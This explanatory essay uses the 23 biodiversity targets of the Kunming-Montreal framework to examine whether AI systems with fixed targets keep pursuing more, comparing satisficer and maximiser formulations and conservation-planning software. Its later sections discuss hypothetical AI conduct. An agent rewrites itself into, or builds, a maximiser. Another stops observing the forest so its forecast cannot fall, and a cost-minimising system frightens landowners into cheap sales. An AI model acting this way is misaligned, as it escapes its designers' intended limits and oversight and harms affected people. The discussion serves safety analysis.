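# Optimization pressure that remains when AI systems pursue fixed environmental targets

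## What the biodiversity targets ask for

A fixed environmental target is a commitment to bring a measured quantity, such as the share of land under conservation, to a stated level by a stated date. Such targets interest people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because they seem to give a capable system a point at which it could stop. An open-ended goal such as "maximise biodiversity" would always give it a reason to do more. A system with a fixed target still might not stop on reaching it, and this possibility is easier to examine with real targets. The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the main international agreement on halting the loss of nature, contains 23 of them. No government has handed the framework to an AI system, so delegating it to one is a thought experiment.

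### The framework and its goals

The Parties to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the framework in Montreal in December 2022. The 196 Parties are the European Union and nearly every country in the world; the United States is the large exception. The name includes Kunming because China presided over the conference and hosted its first part there. The adoption followed four years of consultation and negotiation, according to *Global Biodiversity Framework (GBF)*, a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) page that gives the wording of all the targets.

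The text sets out a vision for 2050, a world living in harmony with nature, and four goals for the same year. Goal A is about protecting and restoring nature, Goal B about people prospering with it, Goal C about sharing the benefits of genetic resources fairly (such as the profit from a drug derived from a rainforest plant), and Goal D about money and cooperation. The mission for 2030 is to halt and reverse biodiversity loss, and the 23 targets are the work to do by that date.

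The framework has no official table of which targets serve which goal. The treaty's secretariat compiled one from countries' own plans and included it in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), a July draft of the findings of the first progress review. It counted a global target as serving a goal if at least one in three national targets from any region linked the two. By this measure, 15 targets serve Goal A, 19 serve Goal B, two serve Goal C and ten serve Goal D. These 46 links mean that the average target serves two goals. This matters to anyone considering delegating a single target, because the target is only a means to goals stated elsewhere in the framework.

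The phrase "nature positive" often appears alongside the framework. Conservation groups and companies use it for the aim of halting and reversing the loss of nature by 2030, measured from 2020, with full recovery by 2050. This aim is close to the framework's mission, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for more nature-positive investment when he launched the final progress report in October 2026 (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). But none of the 23 targets contains the phrase. As an instruction, it would be vaguer than many of them because it gives a baseline year and a direction but doesn't specify which species and habitats to count or how to add them up.

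### Sorting the targets by their wording

Most of the targets contain no number. The table sorts all 23 by the most precise requirement in UNEP's published wording.

| Kind of wording | Targets | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with a figure | 2, 3, 19 | 3 | Conservation of at least 30 per cent of land and of sea |
| Cut with a figure | 6, 7, 16, 18 | 4 | Excess nutrient losses down by at least half |
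| End point in words only | 1, 4 | 2 | A halt to human-induced extinction of known threatened species |
| Condition to "ensure" | 5, 9, 10, 14, 21, 22, 23 | 7 | Use of wild species that is sustainable, safe and legal |
| Measures to take | 13, 15, 17 | 3 | Biosafety measures in all countries |
| Direction only | 8, 11, 12, 20 | 4 | Minimal impact of climate change on biodiversity |

A floor is a target met by any result at or above a stated level. Target 3, the best known, has a floor of 30 per cent for land and inland waters and the same floor for the sea. Under Target 2, at least 30 per cent of degraded ecosystems should be under effective restoration by 2030. Under Target 19, governments are to mobilise at least US$200 billion a year for biodiversity from all public and private sources.

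The four cuts concern harms. By 2030, the rate at which invasive species arrive and establish themselves should fall by at least half (Target 6), as should the loss of excess nutrients and the overall risk from pesticides (Target 7). Target 16 includes halving global food waste. Under Target 18, governments are to cut at least $500 billion a year from subsidies and other incentives that damage nature. Each required cut sets a ceiling on what remains. Nutrient losses, for example, must end at or below half their starting level.

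These seven are the only threshold targets in the framework, meaning goals that count as met once a measured quantity reaches a stated level. Targets 1 and 4 nearly qualify, since Target 1 is to bring the loss of areas of high biodiversity importance "close to zero" and Target 4 is to halt extinctions, which implies a level of zero. The other fourteen targets state no level. Some of these could still be met in principle. If every harvest of wild plants and animals were sustainable, safe and legal, the core of Target 5 would be met and would only need maintaining. But the text includes no measure of this, so anyone giving the target to an AI system would first have to invent one. Target 8 is worse because it says "minimise", and a smaller impact is always better. An engineer who copied it faithfully into an AI system's objective would have written the kind of open-ended goal that fixed targets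 are supposed to replace.

Even the seven numerical targets mix figures with unquantified terms. The 30 per cent in Target 3 comes with conditions, including that the areas be effectively managed, ecologically representative, well connected and equitably governed, with respect for the rights of indigenous peoples. Target 16 has an exact figure for food waste but only the word "significantly" for overconsumption. Nearly all the figures carry the words "at least", and no target sets an upper limit on conservation, so a world that conserved 60 per cent of its land would satisfy the figure in Target 3 just as fully as one that conserved 30.

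The secretariat explains in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consolidated guidance notes for the targets of the Kunming-Montreal Biodiversity Framework* (2024) that the 30 per cent in Target 3 is a global total, so a crowded country could stay below it if others went above it. Target 2 requires only that effective restoration has begun, because ecosystems recover slowly. An agent aiming at the letter of Target 2 would need to start projects on the right number of hectares, which is much easier than restoring those hectares to health.

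### Two meanings of "binding"

The Convention is a treaty that binds its Parties in international law, but the framework is only a decision they took at one of their conferences. Governments and most lawyers treat it as a political commitment, and a country that misses a target faces no penalty. The treaty does oblige Parties to draw up national biodiversity strategies and report on their actions. However, each government chooses its own national targets and, by design, reports against those rather than the global ones, as the Convention on Biological Diversity explains in the July draft. This gives governments considerable room to aim lower than the global targets. *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar, 2026) cites a 2025 investigation by Carbon Brief and the *Guardian*, which found that more than half of the countries with UN biodiversity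 plans had not committed to 30 per cent within their own borders.

"Binding" has another sense in planning and engineering. Constraints are jointly binding when they must all hold at once. A kitchen plan that meets its budget and fits the floor area but misses its completion date fails, whether or not the date is legally binding. A planner who took the framework literally would treat its 23 targets this way and reject any plan that met only 22 of them, even by a wide margin, and even where meeting one target makes another harder to meet. "Jointly binding" always has this sense below.

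### Where the targets stood after Yerevan

The Parties carried out their first global review of progress at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They based it on the Convention on Biological Diversity's *State of Biodiversity Action* (2026), which Guterres had launched there on 15 October. According to the Convention, nearly 90 per cent of Parties have set national targets, close to 60 per cent have national strategies and over 70 per cent have sent in reports. But fewer than half of the national targets that governments assessed are on track. In the July draft, the share on track for each global target ranged from 26 per cent for Target 18, on harmful subsidies, to 50 per cent for Target 3.

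The conference closed with the finding that the world is off track to meet the 23 targets by 2030. In response, the Parties adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a negotiated list whose main priorities include harmful subsidies and support for developing countries, according to the secretariat's announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). The next conference is in Ecuador in 2028, two years before the deadline.

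In July, Dunne and colleagues reported in the press that countries were falling short on 22 of the 23 targets, a count that needs careful reading. It came from a scorecard in the draft, where the secretariat had given each target a score between 0 and 1. Half of the score came from governments' own assessments, adjusted for how much of the global target their national targets covered, and half came from indicators. Scores of 0.75 or more were rated green, and only Target 8, on climate change, qualified, with exactly 0.75. Governments rated only 43 per cent of their national targets under Target 8 as on track or achieved, and only 18 per cent of Parties had supplied any quantitative data for it. Targets 8, 5 and 21 had the three highest scores, and none of them sets a numerical goal.

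The secretariat's launch statement for the final report does not use the count of 22. Xinhua's *UN report warns global biodiversity action off track, urges implementation* (2026) has the headline finding as none of the 23 targets presenting a fully positive picture, and that sentence was already in the July draft. Dwyer (2026), in *COP17*, a tracker that Carbon Brief published on the day of the launch, does repeat "22 of 23", but with a link back to the July article, and the scores for Targets 1 to 4 are the same as the draft's. So the overall verdict barely moved between July and October. "22 of 23" is a fair description of the draft's colour scheme and a poor description of the world, because even the draft did not treat Target 8 as met. (A different 22 is also in circulation. National targets touch on an average of 22 of the 23 global ones, which is a measure of how much countries have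 promised to work on.)

Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, which presents the official running count for Target 3 from the global database, put coverage in August 2026 at 18.45 per cent of land and inland waters and 10.03 per cent of the sea. These totals include formal protected areas and a smaller group of places, such as some working landscapes, where management helps biodiversity but which are not legally designated as protected areas. Together for the Ocean, a campaign coalition, reports in *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 remains within* (2026) that coverage will reach about 27 per cent on land and 12 per cent at sea by 2030 if governments deliver what they have already promised. The coalition helped to produce the assessment behind these projections.

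Neves (2026), in *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras*, reported on a study that puts 26.8 per cent of land under some type of conservation already, which would leave the world 3.2 percentage points short of the target, compared with 11.55 points on the official figure. Cornwall (2026), in *We’re way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, described land that earlier tallies had overlooked, from sacred sites to watershed reserves, and added that the world may reach its goal by conserving the wrong places. Many governments said in their national reports that they hold newer data than the official database contains, so the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) has asked them for updates.

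Counting only land and sea where protection works would lower the figures. Around 10 per cent of the ocean has been designated, but Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026) lists only 3.5 per cent as effectively protected. Fewer than 7 per cent of protected and conserved areas have reported any assessment of how well their management works, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). The same assessment cites a study of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, 73 per cent of which lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. An AI system told to reach 30 per cent would have very different amounts of work to do depending on which of these quantities its owners used to measure progress. On some of them, it could make progress by reclassifying land without changing how anyone uses it.

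The money targets have the same weakness to a greater degree. Dunne and colleagues note that countries reported raising $186.4 billion for biodiversity over four years, while the target is at least $200 billion every year. The 22 countries that submitted figures on harmful subsidies reported a combined average of $67 billion a year. Target 18 requires a cut of $500 billion a year, several times more than all the harmful subsidies recorded in the review, although outside estimates put the true total in the trillions. Even if the target were met, nobody could show it until governments report more of what they spend.

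### Maximisers, satisficers and the question

A cake sale can explain the four terms used in the argument about AI systems. A parent wants to raise £100 for a school trip by selling cakes at either the school gate or the town fair. The school gate will certainly bring in £110. The fair will bring in £300 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, with a 50% chance of each.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The fair's expected value is 0.5 × £300 + 0.5 × £0 = £150, and the gate's is £110. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected value, so it chooses the fair, but it would switch to any option worth £151. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected value reaches a set level. If that level is £100, both options qualify, and the definition doesn't favour the gate. A satisficing parent might well follow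 the rule, choose the fair, and end up with no money because of rain.

Optimization pressure is the degree to which an objective still rewards a system for further action, search or control. If the parent's objective is "as much money as possible", the pressure never ends. The parent can always bake another tray or look for a better pitch, and would benefit from controlling who gets each pitch. If the objective is "have £100", the pressure should disappear once the parent has £100 and is sure of it.

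Suppose a capable AI system takes the parent's place and Target 3 replaces the £100. The official count for land is 18.45 per cent, and the system is told to raise it to at least 30 per cent by the end of 2030. Does a system told only to reach 30 per cent have any reason to do more?

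## How the objective is written, and whether it rewards going past the target

Whether an AI system is rewarded for going past a target depends on how someone turns the instruction into a formula. "Reach at least 30 per cent" is clear enough as a policy commitment, but a system that has to choose between plans also needs a rule for how sure it must be of success and how to choose between two plans that both succeed.

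### Six formulas for one target

Let x be the percentage of a region's land under conservation at the deadline. Nobody knows x in advance, so each plan has a range of possible values for x, each with a probability. In the formulas below, E[x] is the expected value of x, P(x ≥ 30) is the probability that x is at least 30, and min(x, 30) is the smaller of x and 30.

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
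| Expected-value floor | Accept any plan with E[x] ≥ 30 | The average result must be at least 30 |
| Capped objective | Maximise E[min(x, 30)] | Count every result above 30 as 30, then pick the plan with the highest average |
| Probability floor | Accept any plan with P(x ≥ 30) ≥ p | The chance of success must be at least p, for example 0.9 |
| Best chance | Maximise P(x ≥ 30) | Pick the plan most likely to succeed |
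| Least cost | Minimise cost, subject to x ≥ 30 | Pick the cheapest plan that reaches 30, either for certain or with probability at least p |
| Band | Accept any plan with 30 ≤ x ≤ u | The result must lie between 30 and an upper limit u, for example 35 |

The satisficer in the cake sale follows the expected-value floor. Like the probability floor and the band, this rule only sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable. The capped objective, the best-chance rule and the least-cost rule rank plans from best to worst, so an agent that follows one of them is a maximiser, though not of land. Under the best-chance rule, the agent maximises the probability of success, which is the plan's expected value if success is worth 1 and failure 0.

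### Four plans for one region

Suppose a region has four plans to choose from, with costs in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Result (per cent of land) | Cost | E[x] | E[min(x, 30)] | P(x ≥ 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 for certain | 10 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| B | 45 for certain | 25 | 45 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 or 60, with equal chance | 15 | 40 | 25 | 0.5 |
| D | 31 with chance 0.9, 25 with chance 0.1 | 8 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

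An agent told to maximise land would choose B. The expected-value floor accepts all four plans, including C, which misses the target half the time. In C's average, the 60 makes up for the 20. This floor does not reward raising the average above 30, but it lets overshoot in one outcome offset failure in another. It would also accept a plan with a 30 per cent chance of conserving all the land in the region and a 70 per cent chance of conserving none.

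A share of land can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits how bad these gambles can get, but there is no such limit on money. A one-in-a-thousand chance of raising $200 trillion has an expected value of $200 billion, which is enough to meet Target 19. A reader made the same objection to *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong about agents that make paperclips. If the target is an expected nine paperclips, the agent can accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹, because the expected number is ten. The reader preferred the capped objective, under which the gamble is worth almost nothing.

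Under the capped objective, A and B tie at 30. Plan D scores 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 25 = 29.5, and C scores only 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25, because its 60 now counts as 30. A and B also tie under the best-chance rule, as both are certain to succeed. A probability floor of 0.9 accepts A, B and D, and raising it to 0.95 excludes D.

The least-cost rule selects a single plan, which depends on how certain success must be. If success must be certain, the rule selects A. If a probability of 0.9 is enough, it selects D, which costs $2 million less than A but has a one-in-ten chance of ending at 25 per cent. If the target is a band from 30 to 35 per cent, only A is certain to comply. Plan B always lands outside the band, and D has a 0.9 chance of landing inside it.

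A floor permits overshoot but does not reward it, so Plan B, which overshoots by 15 points, remains eligible under four of the six formulas, and none of those four ranks it above Plan A.

### What settles a tie

Something other than the target has to decide between A and B, perhaps a random draw, a habit the system picked up in training, or the order in which it thought of the plans. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, traces the idea of satisficing to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that the classic rules of rational choice demand calculations no human could carry out. A person with limited time takes the first option they find that is good enough. An agent that works this way will conserve 45 per cent of the region if it considers B before A.

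Ties also occur in real planning. *Comprehensive and representative conservation planning for biodiversity of ice‐free Antarctica*, a 2026 study, used a capped objective, in which software minimised the shortfall from a set of targets within a limit on total area. The planners tried limits from 5 to 50 per cent of the sites. All the targets were met at 15 per cent, and a larger area brought no further benefit by the study's own measure. The planners chose 17 per cent, partly because it matched an older international target for protected areas. The extra two percentage points are harmless in this case, but the objective scored both limits equally, so the reason for choosing between them had to come from outside it.

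### Why a cap gives little restraint today

A capped objective does not limit a system's ambition until the target is within reach. The official figure for land is 18.45 per cent, and the target is 30. Suppose a system can choose between guaranteed results of 20, 24 and 28. All three are below 30, so min(x, 30) equals x and every extra point of land adds a full point to the score. The capped objective therefore ranks the results exactly as a maximiser would, with 28 first.

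The two objectives can rank options differently when a gamble has some results above 30. Compare a certain 24 with an even chance of 15 or 40. The gamble has an expected value of 27.5, so a maximiser takes it. Its capped value is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 30 = 22.5, so an agent with the capped objective takes the certain 24. The cap usefully makes the agent more careful with gambles, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to add land while the total is below 30. A system given a capped version of Target 3 today would have 11.55 points to gain before the cap affected its choices between certain outcomes. The same applies to other numerical targets that the world is far from meeting.

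The best-chance rule is worse in this situation because it gives no credit for a near miss. An agent following it would choose a 1 per cent chance of conserving 30 per cent, with nothing conserved otherwise, over a certain 29 per cent. The capped objective scores the certain result at 29 and the gamble at 0.3. An agent that maximises its chance of success has a strong incentive to take drastic measures when a deadline is close and the target is nearly out of reach.

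### Armstrong's button

The tie between A and B is an instance of a wider problem. In 2015 Armstrong argued that the main problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. The definition doesn't require a satisficer to do only the minimum needed to reach its goal, although people picture it that way.

His example is an agent whose utility depends on how many paperclips it makes, by a formula that gets stranger as the number grows. Beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ paperclips, for instance, human frowns also start to add utility. The agent accepts any course of action with an expected utility of at least 0.5. It can meet that threshold within the next minute by pressing a button that makes one paperclip.

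The agent satisfies its rule by pressing the button, whatever else it does first. It could write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction before pressing it, or send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. It could also rewrite itself as a program that only presses buttons, or as a maximiser of paperclips or nearly anything else, so long as the button gets pressed. The strange parts of the formula are irrelevant to an agent that makes one paperclip and stops, but they would matter a great deal if it became a maximiser. Armstrong concluded that designers have to deliberately build in any restraint they want.

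Several readers replied that a preference for less effort solves the problem. A worker who is paid to make some paperclips, but would rather be at the pub, will make as few as the job allows. On this view, nobody needs to forbid the fan fiction or the cream cheese, because both are a lot of work. The reply also gives a sensible answer for the region, because any penalty on spending or effort favors A, which costs $10 million, over B, which costs $25 million.

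The reply that an agent will meet its goal with the least effort describes people well, but it works by adding a term to the objective. Such an agent is following the least-cost rule, so the reply is an example of the deliberate design that Armstrong called for. People get tired whether or not anyone plans it, but software is penalized for effort only if its designers include a penalty and decide what counts as effort. If they penalize only computing time, the penalty for writing to ten thousand landowners may be little higher than for writing to ten.

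Armstrong's argument is that the target determines little of what a satisficer does. It doesn't imply that the cream cheese option is likely, since any real system does something definite and its training may well exclude the absurd options. Ties are normal for a satisficer because every plan above the threshold is equally acceptable. Maximisers can face ties too, as a commenter on the 2011 post pointed out, but two plans seldom have exactly the same expected value.

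### The least-cost rule in conservation planning

Conservation planners have used the least-cost rule since the 1990s, so there is a record of its effects on real land. One well-known program that applies it is Marxan, first written by Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham. Game and Grantham (2008), in *Marxan User Manual*, explain that Marxan mainly solves the "minimum set" problem, which is to meet every conservation target at the lowest total cost. One of their examples is a reserve network containing at least 30 per cent of every vegetation type. They favor keeping costs down because governments are more likely to carry out a plan that is cheap and disrupts fewer people. Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020) updated the manual for later versions of the program, which is still in use.

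The planner first divides the region into planning units, such as the squares of a grid. Let zᵢ be 1 if the plan includes unit i and 0 if it doesn't. The unit costs cᵢ and contains an amount rᵢⱼ of feature j, which might be a species or a habitat, and Tⱼ is the target for that feature. The documentation of a newer program, prioritizr's *Add minimum set objective*, states the problem in two lines:

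Minimise Σᵢ zᵢcᵢ

subject to Σᵢ zᵢrᵢⱼ ≥ Tⱼ for every feature j

The first line adds up the cost of the chosen units. The second requires the chosen units to contain enough of each feature. Neither line rewards exceeding a target.

Finding the lowest-cost combination is hard because even 200 planning units allow about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible networks. Marxan gives each candidate network a score, where lower is better, and searches for a low one. The score is the total cost plus a penalty for each target that the network misses. The penalty for a target falls to zero once the network meets it. Users can add a penalty for the length of the network's boundary, which discourages scattered fragments, and another for exceeding a budget.

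A small example, extended from Game and Grantham, shows how the search works. The target is 10 units of one feature, and there are four possible sites.

| Site | Cost | Amount of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 3 |
| 2 | $4 | 5 |
| 3 | $5 | 5 |
| 4 | $8 | 6 |

The best answer is sites 2 and 3, which together contain exactly 10 for $9. But suppose the search has reached sites 1 and 4, which contain 9 for $10. Marxan's basic penalty for missing the whole target is an estimate of the cost of meeting it, which is $11 here. This network lacks a tenth of the target, so its penalty is $1.10. No remaining site costs that little, and a search that only accepted improvements would stop there, one short of the target.

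Users can prevent this by raising the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 4, the penalty becomes $4.40, so buying site 2 for $4 is worthwhile. The network then contains 14, well above the target, but the cost term works against overshoot. Since the excess earns nothing, the search improves the score by dropping site 1, which leaves 11 for $12.

The network is still $3 more expensive than the best one, and any single addition or removal would make its score worse. Marxan gets out of such dead ends with simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metals. It picks a site at random and calculates how adding it, or removing it if it is already in the network, would change the score. Early in the run it often accepts changes that make the score worse. It accepts fewer of these as a number called the temperature falls, until it accepts only improvements. Here it could add site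 3, raising the cost to $17, and then drop site 4, lowering it to $9. Repeated runs give planners a range of good networks to discuss, though not always the best one. The program prioritizr instead uses exact methods that meet every target whenever possible.

The same software can express most of the other formulas. Quantargo's *Add an objective*, a copy of prioritizr's documentation, lists an objective that minimises shortfalls within a budget, which is capped, and another that secures as much of every feature as the budget allows, which is open-ended. Switching between them takes one line of code. The extension robust.prioritizr lets planners set a confidence level, as in the least-cost rule with p = 0.9. According to its documentation, demanding more certainty can raise costs or leave no plan that qualifies. The *targets* in oppr, a related program for choosing conservation projects, are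 themselves probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance that a species persists.

Even under the least-cost rule, some overshoot happens by accident. Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning*, ran prioritizr on five datasets, from butterflies in Borneo to the world's land mammals. With a target of 30 per cent of every species' range, average coverage was between 32 per cent for boreal birds and 52 per cent for deep-water corals. Sites are selected whole and contain many species, so a site chosen for a rare species also covers common ones.

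The team then gave the same area to Zonation, a program designed to maximise coverage for all species without using targets. Average coverage rose to between 38 and 88 per cent, but some species ended up with less coverage than the target would have guaranteed them. The fixed targets protected the species that were hardest to cover, whereas Zonation can reduce coverage for those species and use the area for others.

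### What the cost term leaves out

Under the least-cost rule, a system has no reason to go past 30 per cent but always has a reason to look for a cheaper way to reach it, so the optimization pressure shifts from land to cost. There is no penalty for using anything the cost term omits, and the system will use as much of it as helps to lower the measured cost.

The choice of which cost to minimise can matter a great deal to people living near a reserve. *Costs in conservation* (Adams, 2024) compares three plans for expanding the Mbaracayu Forest Biosphere Reserve in Paraguay, each minimising a different cost. Minimising the conservation organisation's own costs gave the lowest total cost, $3 million, but subsistence smallholders lost $1.2 million in income from the land and local ranchers lost $1.5 million. Minimising smallholders' losses reduced them to $0.3 million but raised the total cost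 to $5.7 million, with large soybean producers losing $1.3 million. Minimising soybean producers' losses reduced them to $0.05 million, while smallholders and ranchers together lost $3.7 million. An AI system given any one of these objectives could report complete success despite the losses to other groups.

The cost term can leave out nature too. Fleury, O’Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, planned a global network of marine reserves covering 30 per cent of the range of each of 773 threatened species. The cost was the value of commercial fishing in the chosen areas. Minimising it steers reserves towards water that few people fish, where protection changes little. Conservationists call these "residual reserves" because they are made from areas nobody else wanted. The network cost $10.9 billion and would have reduced the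 combined harm from fishing, bycatch, shipping and habitat damage by 17.3 per cent.

The researchers then kept the 30 per cent targets and added targets for reducing harm to each species. The reduction rose to 21 per cent, while the plan needed less than 1 per cent more area and cost about 7 per cent more. The first plan lacked this cheap improvement because its objective did not reward it. Neither figure accounts for fishing boats moving elsewhere when a reserve closes their usual waters, which would reduce the benefit of both plans.

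*Multi-Objective Spatial Prioritisation for Protected-Area Network Expansion in Xinjiang, China* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias towards easy places on land. The software penalised sites for human pressure from grazing, roads and mining. With a 30 per cent target for total area, it concentrated its selections in the deserts and remote mountains of the south. The Tianshan Mountains, which are rich in species but under more human pressure, received the least priority. Targets for widespread species could be met at a lower penalty in the south, so the software selected high-penalty northern sites mainly for species that live nowhere else.

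Leaving out money doesn't solve the problem. According to Carwardine, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *Avoiding Costly Conservation Mistakes*, planners are usually told to meet the targets in the smallest possible area, although area can be a poor guide to what conservation costs. Minimizing area treats a hectare of village farmland and a hectare of bare rock as equally expensive. Some planners have little choice. *Integrating local ecological knowledge into systematic conservation planning for seahorse conservation*, a 2025 study, used area because the region had no cost data that varied from place to place.

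Adding more cost data can also make a plan worse. Costs often vary more from place to place than species do, so they tend to dominate the choice of sites. *Sympathy for the Devil*, a marine study from 2016, found that detailed costs could reduce the accidental protection of habitats missing from the planners' maps. Adams argues that unsuitable cost data can be worse than having none, and that planners should sometimes get the information from the people affected, through auctions, bargaining or community planning. In Kubulau, Fiji, planners already had estimates of what fishers would lose but judged them unsuitable, so the community led the planning and used the data as background.

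A least-cost objective gives an AI system a reason to avoid only the harms it counts as costs, so it would have to count harms that planners normally leave to law or common decency. Human planners know without being told that they may not frighten a landowner into selling cheaply. A system whose cost term contained only the purchase price would save money by doing so, and any restraint would have to come from another part of its design.

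### When overshoot does harm

Whether overshoot is a problem depends on what exceeds the target. In the comparison between prioritizr and Zonation, the total area was the same, and the overshoot was in how much of each species' range it covered. Few people would object to that. Extra land is different because people may live on it or make a living from it. If the target is 30 per cent, a network that reaches 32 per cent because the last site was large does no harm if nobody uses the land. A network that takes in farmland to reach 45 per cent could impose losses like those of the Paraguayan smallholders on many more people, even though the target was already met at 30 per cent.

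A system that overshot by removing people from their land would also breach the conditions attached to Target 3, such as respect for indigenous peoples' rights. Han and colleagues note that, in practice, restoration sometimes involves relocating people, and they recommend against strict reserves in such places.

Going past other targets can also be harmless or harmful, depending on how it is done. Cutting nutrient losses by 60 per cent instead of the required 50 is harmless if farmers just waste less fertiliser. But if they grow less food, someone may clear a forest elsewhere to make up the difference. Raising more than $200 billion a year for biodiversity is welcome unless the money comes out of a health budget.

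Overshoot for one species can also harm another. Some birds depend on farmland and would lose habitat if more of it were turned back into forest than a restoration target requires. The conflict is sharper when one species eats the other. Sea otters eat northern abalone, a large edible sea snail, and both species are at risk on Canada's Pacific coast. Chadès, Curtis and Martin examined recovery targets for this pair in a 2012 paper, which *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) cites. A floor for otters alone would permit any number above it, including enough to leave the abalone no chance of recovery. A floor for abalone would limit the otters indirectly, and an upper limit on otters would limit them directly by making their target a band.

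## Whether a system with a modest target would create a maximiser

An agent under the expected-value floor may accept a plan that conserves 45 per cent of a region, but it has no reason to prefer that plan to one that conserves 30. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that this indifference is less reassuring than it looks, because a capable agent might rewrite its own decision rule or build a second system that follows a different one. People who asked for 30 per cent could then end up with a system that always has a reason to conserve more.

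### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's example is an agent that can edit its own code and has a target of nine paperclips. It meets this target once it assigns a 90 per cent probability to having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the argument below, U is whatever the agent's utility measures (paperclips in the post, the percentage of land here).

1. A maximiser of U yields at least as much expected U as a satisficer of U would in its place.
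2. For an agent that can edit its own code, becoming a maximiser is one simple step, while the plan that would otherwise reach the target may be long and complicated.
3. So becoming a maximiser, and leaving the maximiser to carry out the plan, is an easy way to reach the target.

In symbols, the opening premise is E[U | A maximises U] ≥ E[U | A satisfices U], where A is the agent. It holds because a maximiser takes the option with the highest expected U at every decision, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Given the four plans for the region, a land maximiser gets 45 per cent from Plan B. A satisficer also gets 45 per cent if it chooses B, but might get only 30 per cent if it doesn't. The comparison assumes that the two agents are otherwise alike and, as Armstrong noted, that nobody penalises an agent for being a maximiser.

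The inequality is about averages, not the chance of reaching 30 per cent. One reader objected that a satisficer might avoid gambles that attract a maximiser, such as lottery tickets with a positive expected return. Armstrong replied that this caution is what makes a satisficer worse at maximising expected utility. The reply is correct, but it also limits the argument. If the region's only options were Plan A, a certain 30 per cent, and Plan C, an even chance of 20 or 60, a land maximiser would choose C for its average of 40 and miss the target half the time. An agent under the expected-value floor could accept the rewrite, but one that had to be 90 per cent sure of reaching 30 would have to reject it.

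### Permitted or preferred

An agent under the expected-value floor can compare a future in which it keeps its rule with one in which it becomes a land maximiser. The inequality leaves three possibilities.

| Expected result if it keeps its rule | Expected result if it becomes a maximiser | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 30 or more | Both |
| Below 30 | 30 or more | Only the rewrite |
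| Below 30 | Below 30 | Neither |

Keeping the rule is not the only acceptable option in any row, because the maximiser's expected result is always at least as high. So whenever the agent could succeed as it is, it could also accept becoming a maximiser. *Other-izing*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point for any threshold. In *Reflective stability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes satisficers as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because they will approve another satisficer as a successor but may also approve a maximiser. A paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal because it only tries to build other paperclip maximisers.

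An agent can approve of a successor without preferring it. If the futures with and without the rewrite are both acceptable, the agent has no reason to choose the rewrite. Armstrong expects the rewrite because it is easier than the alternative, but the expected-value floor doesn't take ease into account, so something else must make the agent favour the easier option.

An agent that takes the first option that is good enough, like Simon's satisficer, could create a maximiser because of the order in which it considers its options. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that such an agent would rewrite itself as a maximiser if it came across easy options first and the rewrite were one of them. How easy the rewrite is depends on the software. In prioritizr, it takes one line of code. Training spreads a neural network's behaviour across a huge number of parameters, so there is no single line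 to change, and the network would probably have to retrain itself and check the result.

Another reader asked why a satisficer that was already doing well enough wouldn't be content to remain one. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not. If staying always met it, he argued, the agent would stay as it was forever and never get anything done. This reply treats keeping a rule as if it meant doing nothing. A satisficer that expects to carry out Plan A next year already forecasts that it will reach 30, and it can carry out Plan A while keeping its rule. The reader's objection is therefore sound for an agent whose forecast is at or above the target, because that agent has no reason to become a maximiser, even though its rule permits it.

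Designers might try to keep the agent satisfied with its target by requiring it never to let its expected result fall below that level. A reply in the same discussion was that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off, because a forecast can't fall if no new information arrives. A conservation system, for example, could meet the requirement by no longer looking at satellite images of the forest.

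### When switching is the only way to succeed

A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer has to change. The original case is a game show with paperclips as prizes, but land works just as well. Suppose a court ruling as unpredictable as a coin toss decides what a region can do. If the ruling goes badly, the region ends up with 28 per cent of its land under conservation. If it goes well, the system is first offered a plan that yields 30 per cent, and if it declines, it can have one that yields 32. The system's target is an expected value of 30 per cent.

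Before the toss, the system predicts how it will behave afterwards. If it remains a satisficer, it will accept the plan worth 30, because by then 30 is good enough. Its expected result is 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 30 = 29, which misses the target. A maximiser would choose the plan worth 32 instead, with an expected result of 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 32 = 30, so becoming a maximiser would meet the target.

If the satisficer takes the 32 plan with probability q after a good toss, its expected result is 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × (30 + 2q) = 29 + q, which reaches 30 only if q = 1. The system must therefore guarantee in advance that it will always refuse an offer it would otherwise accept.

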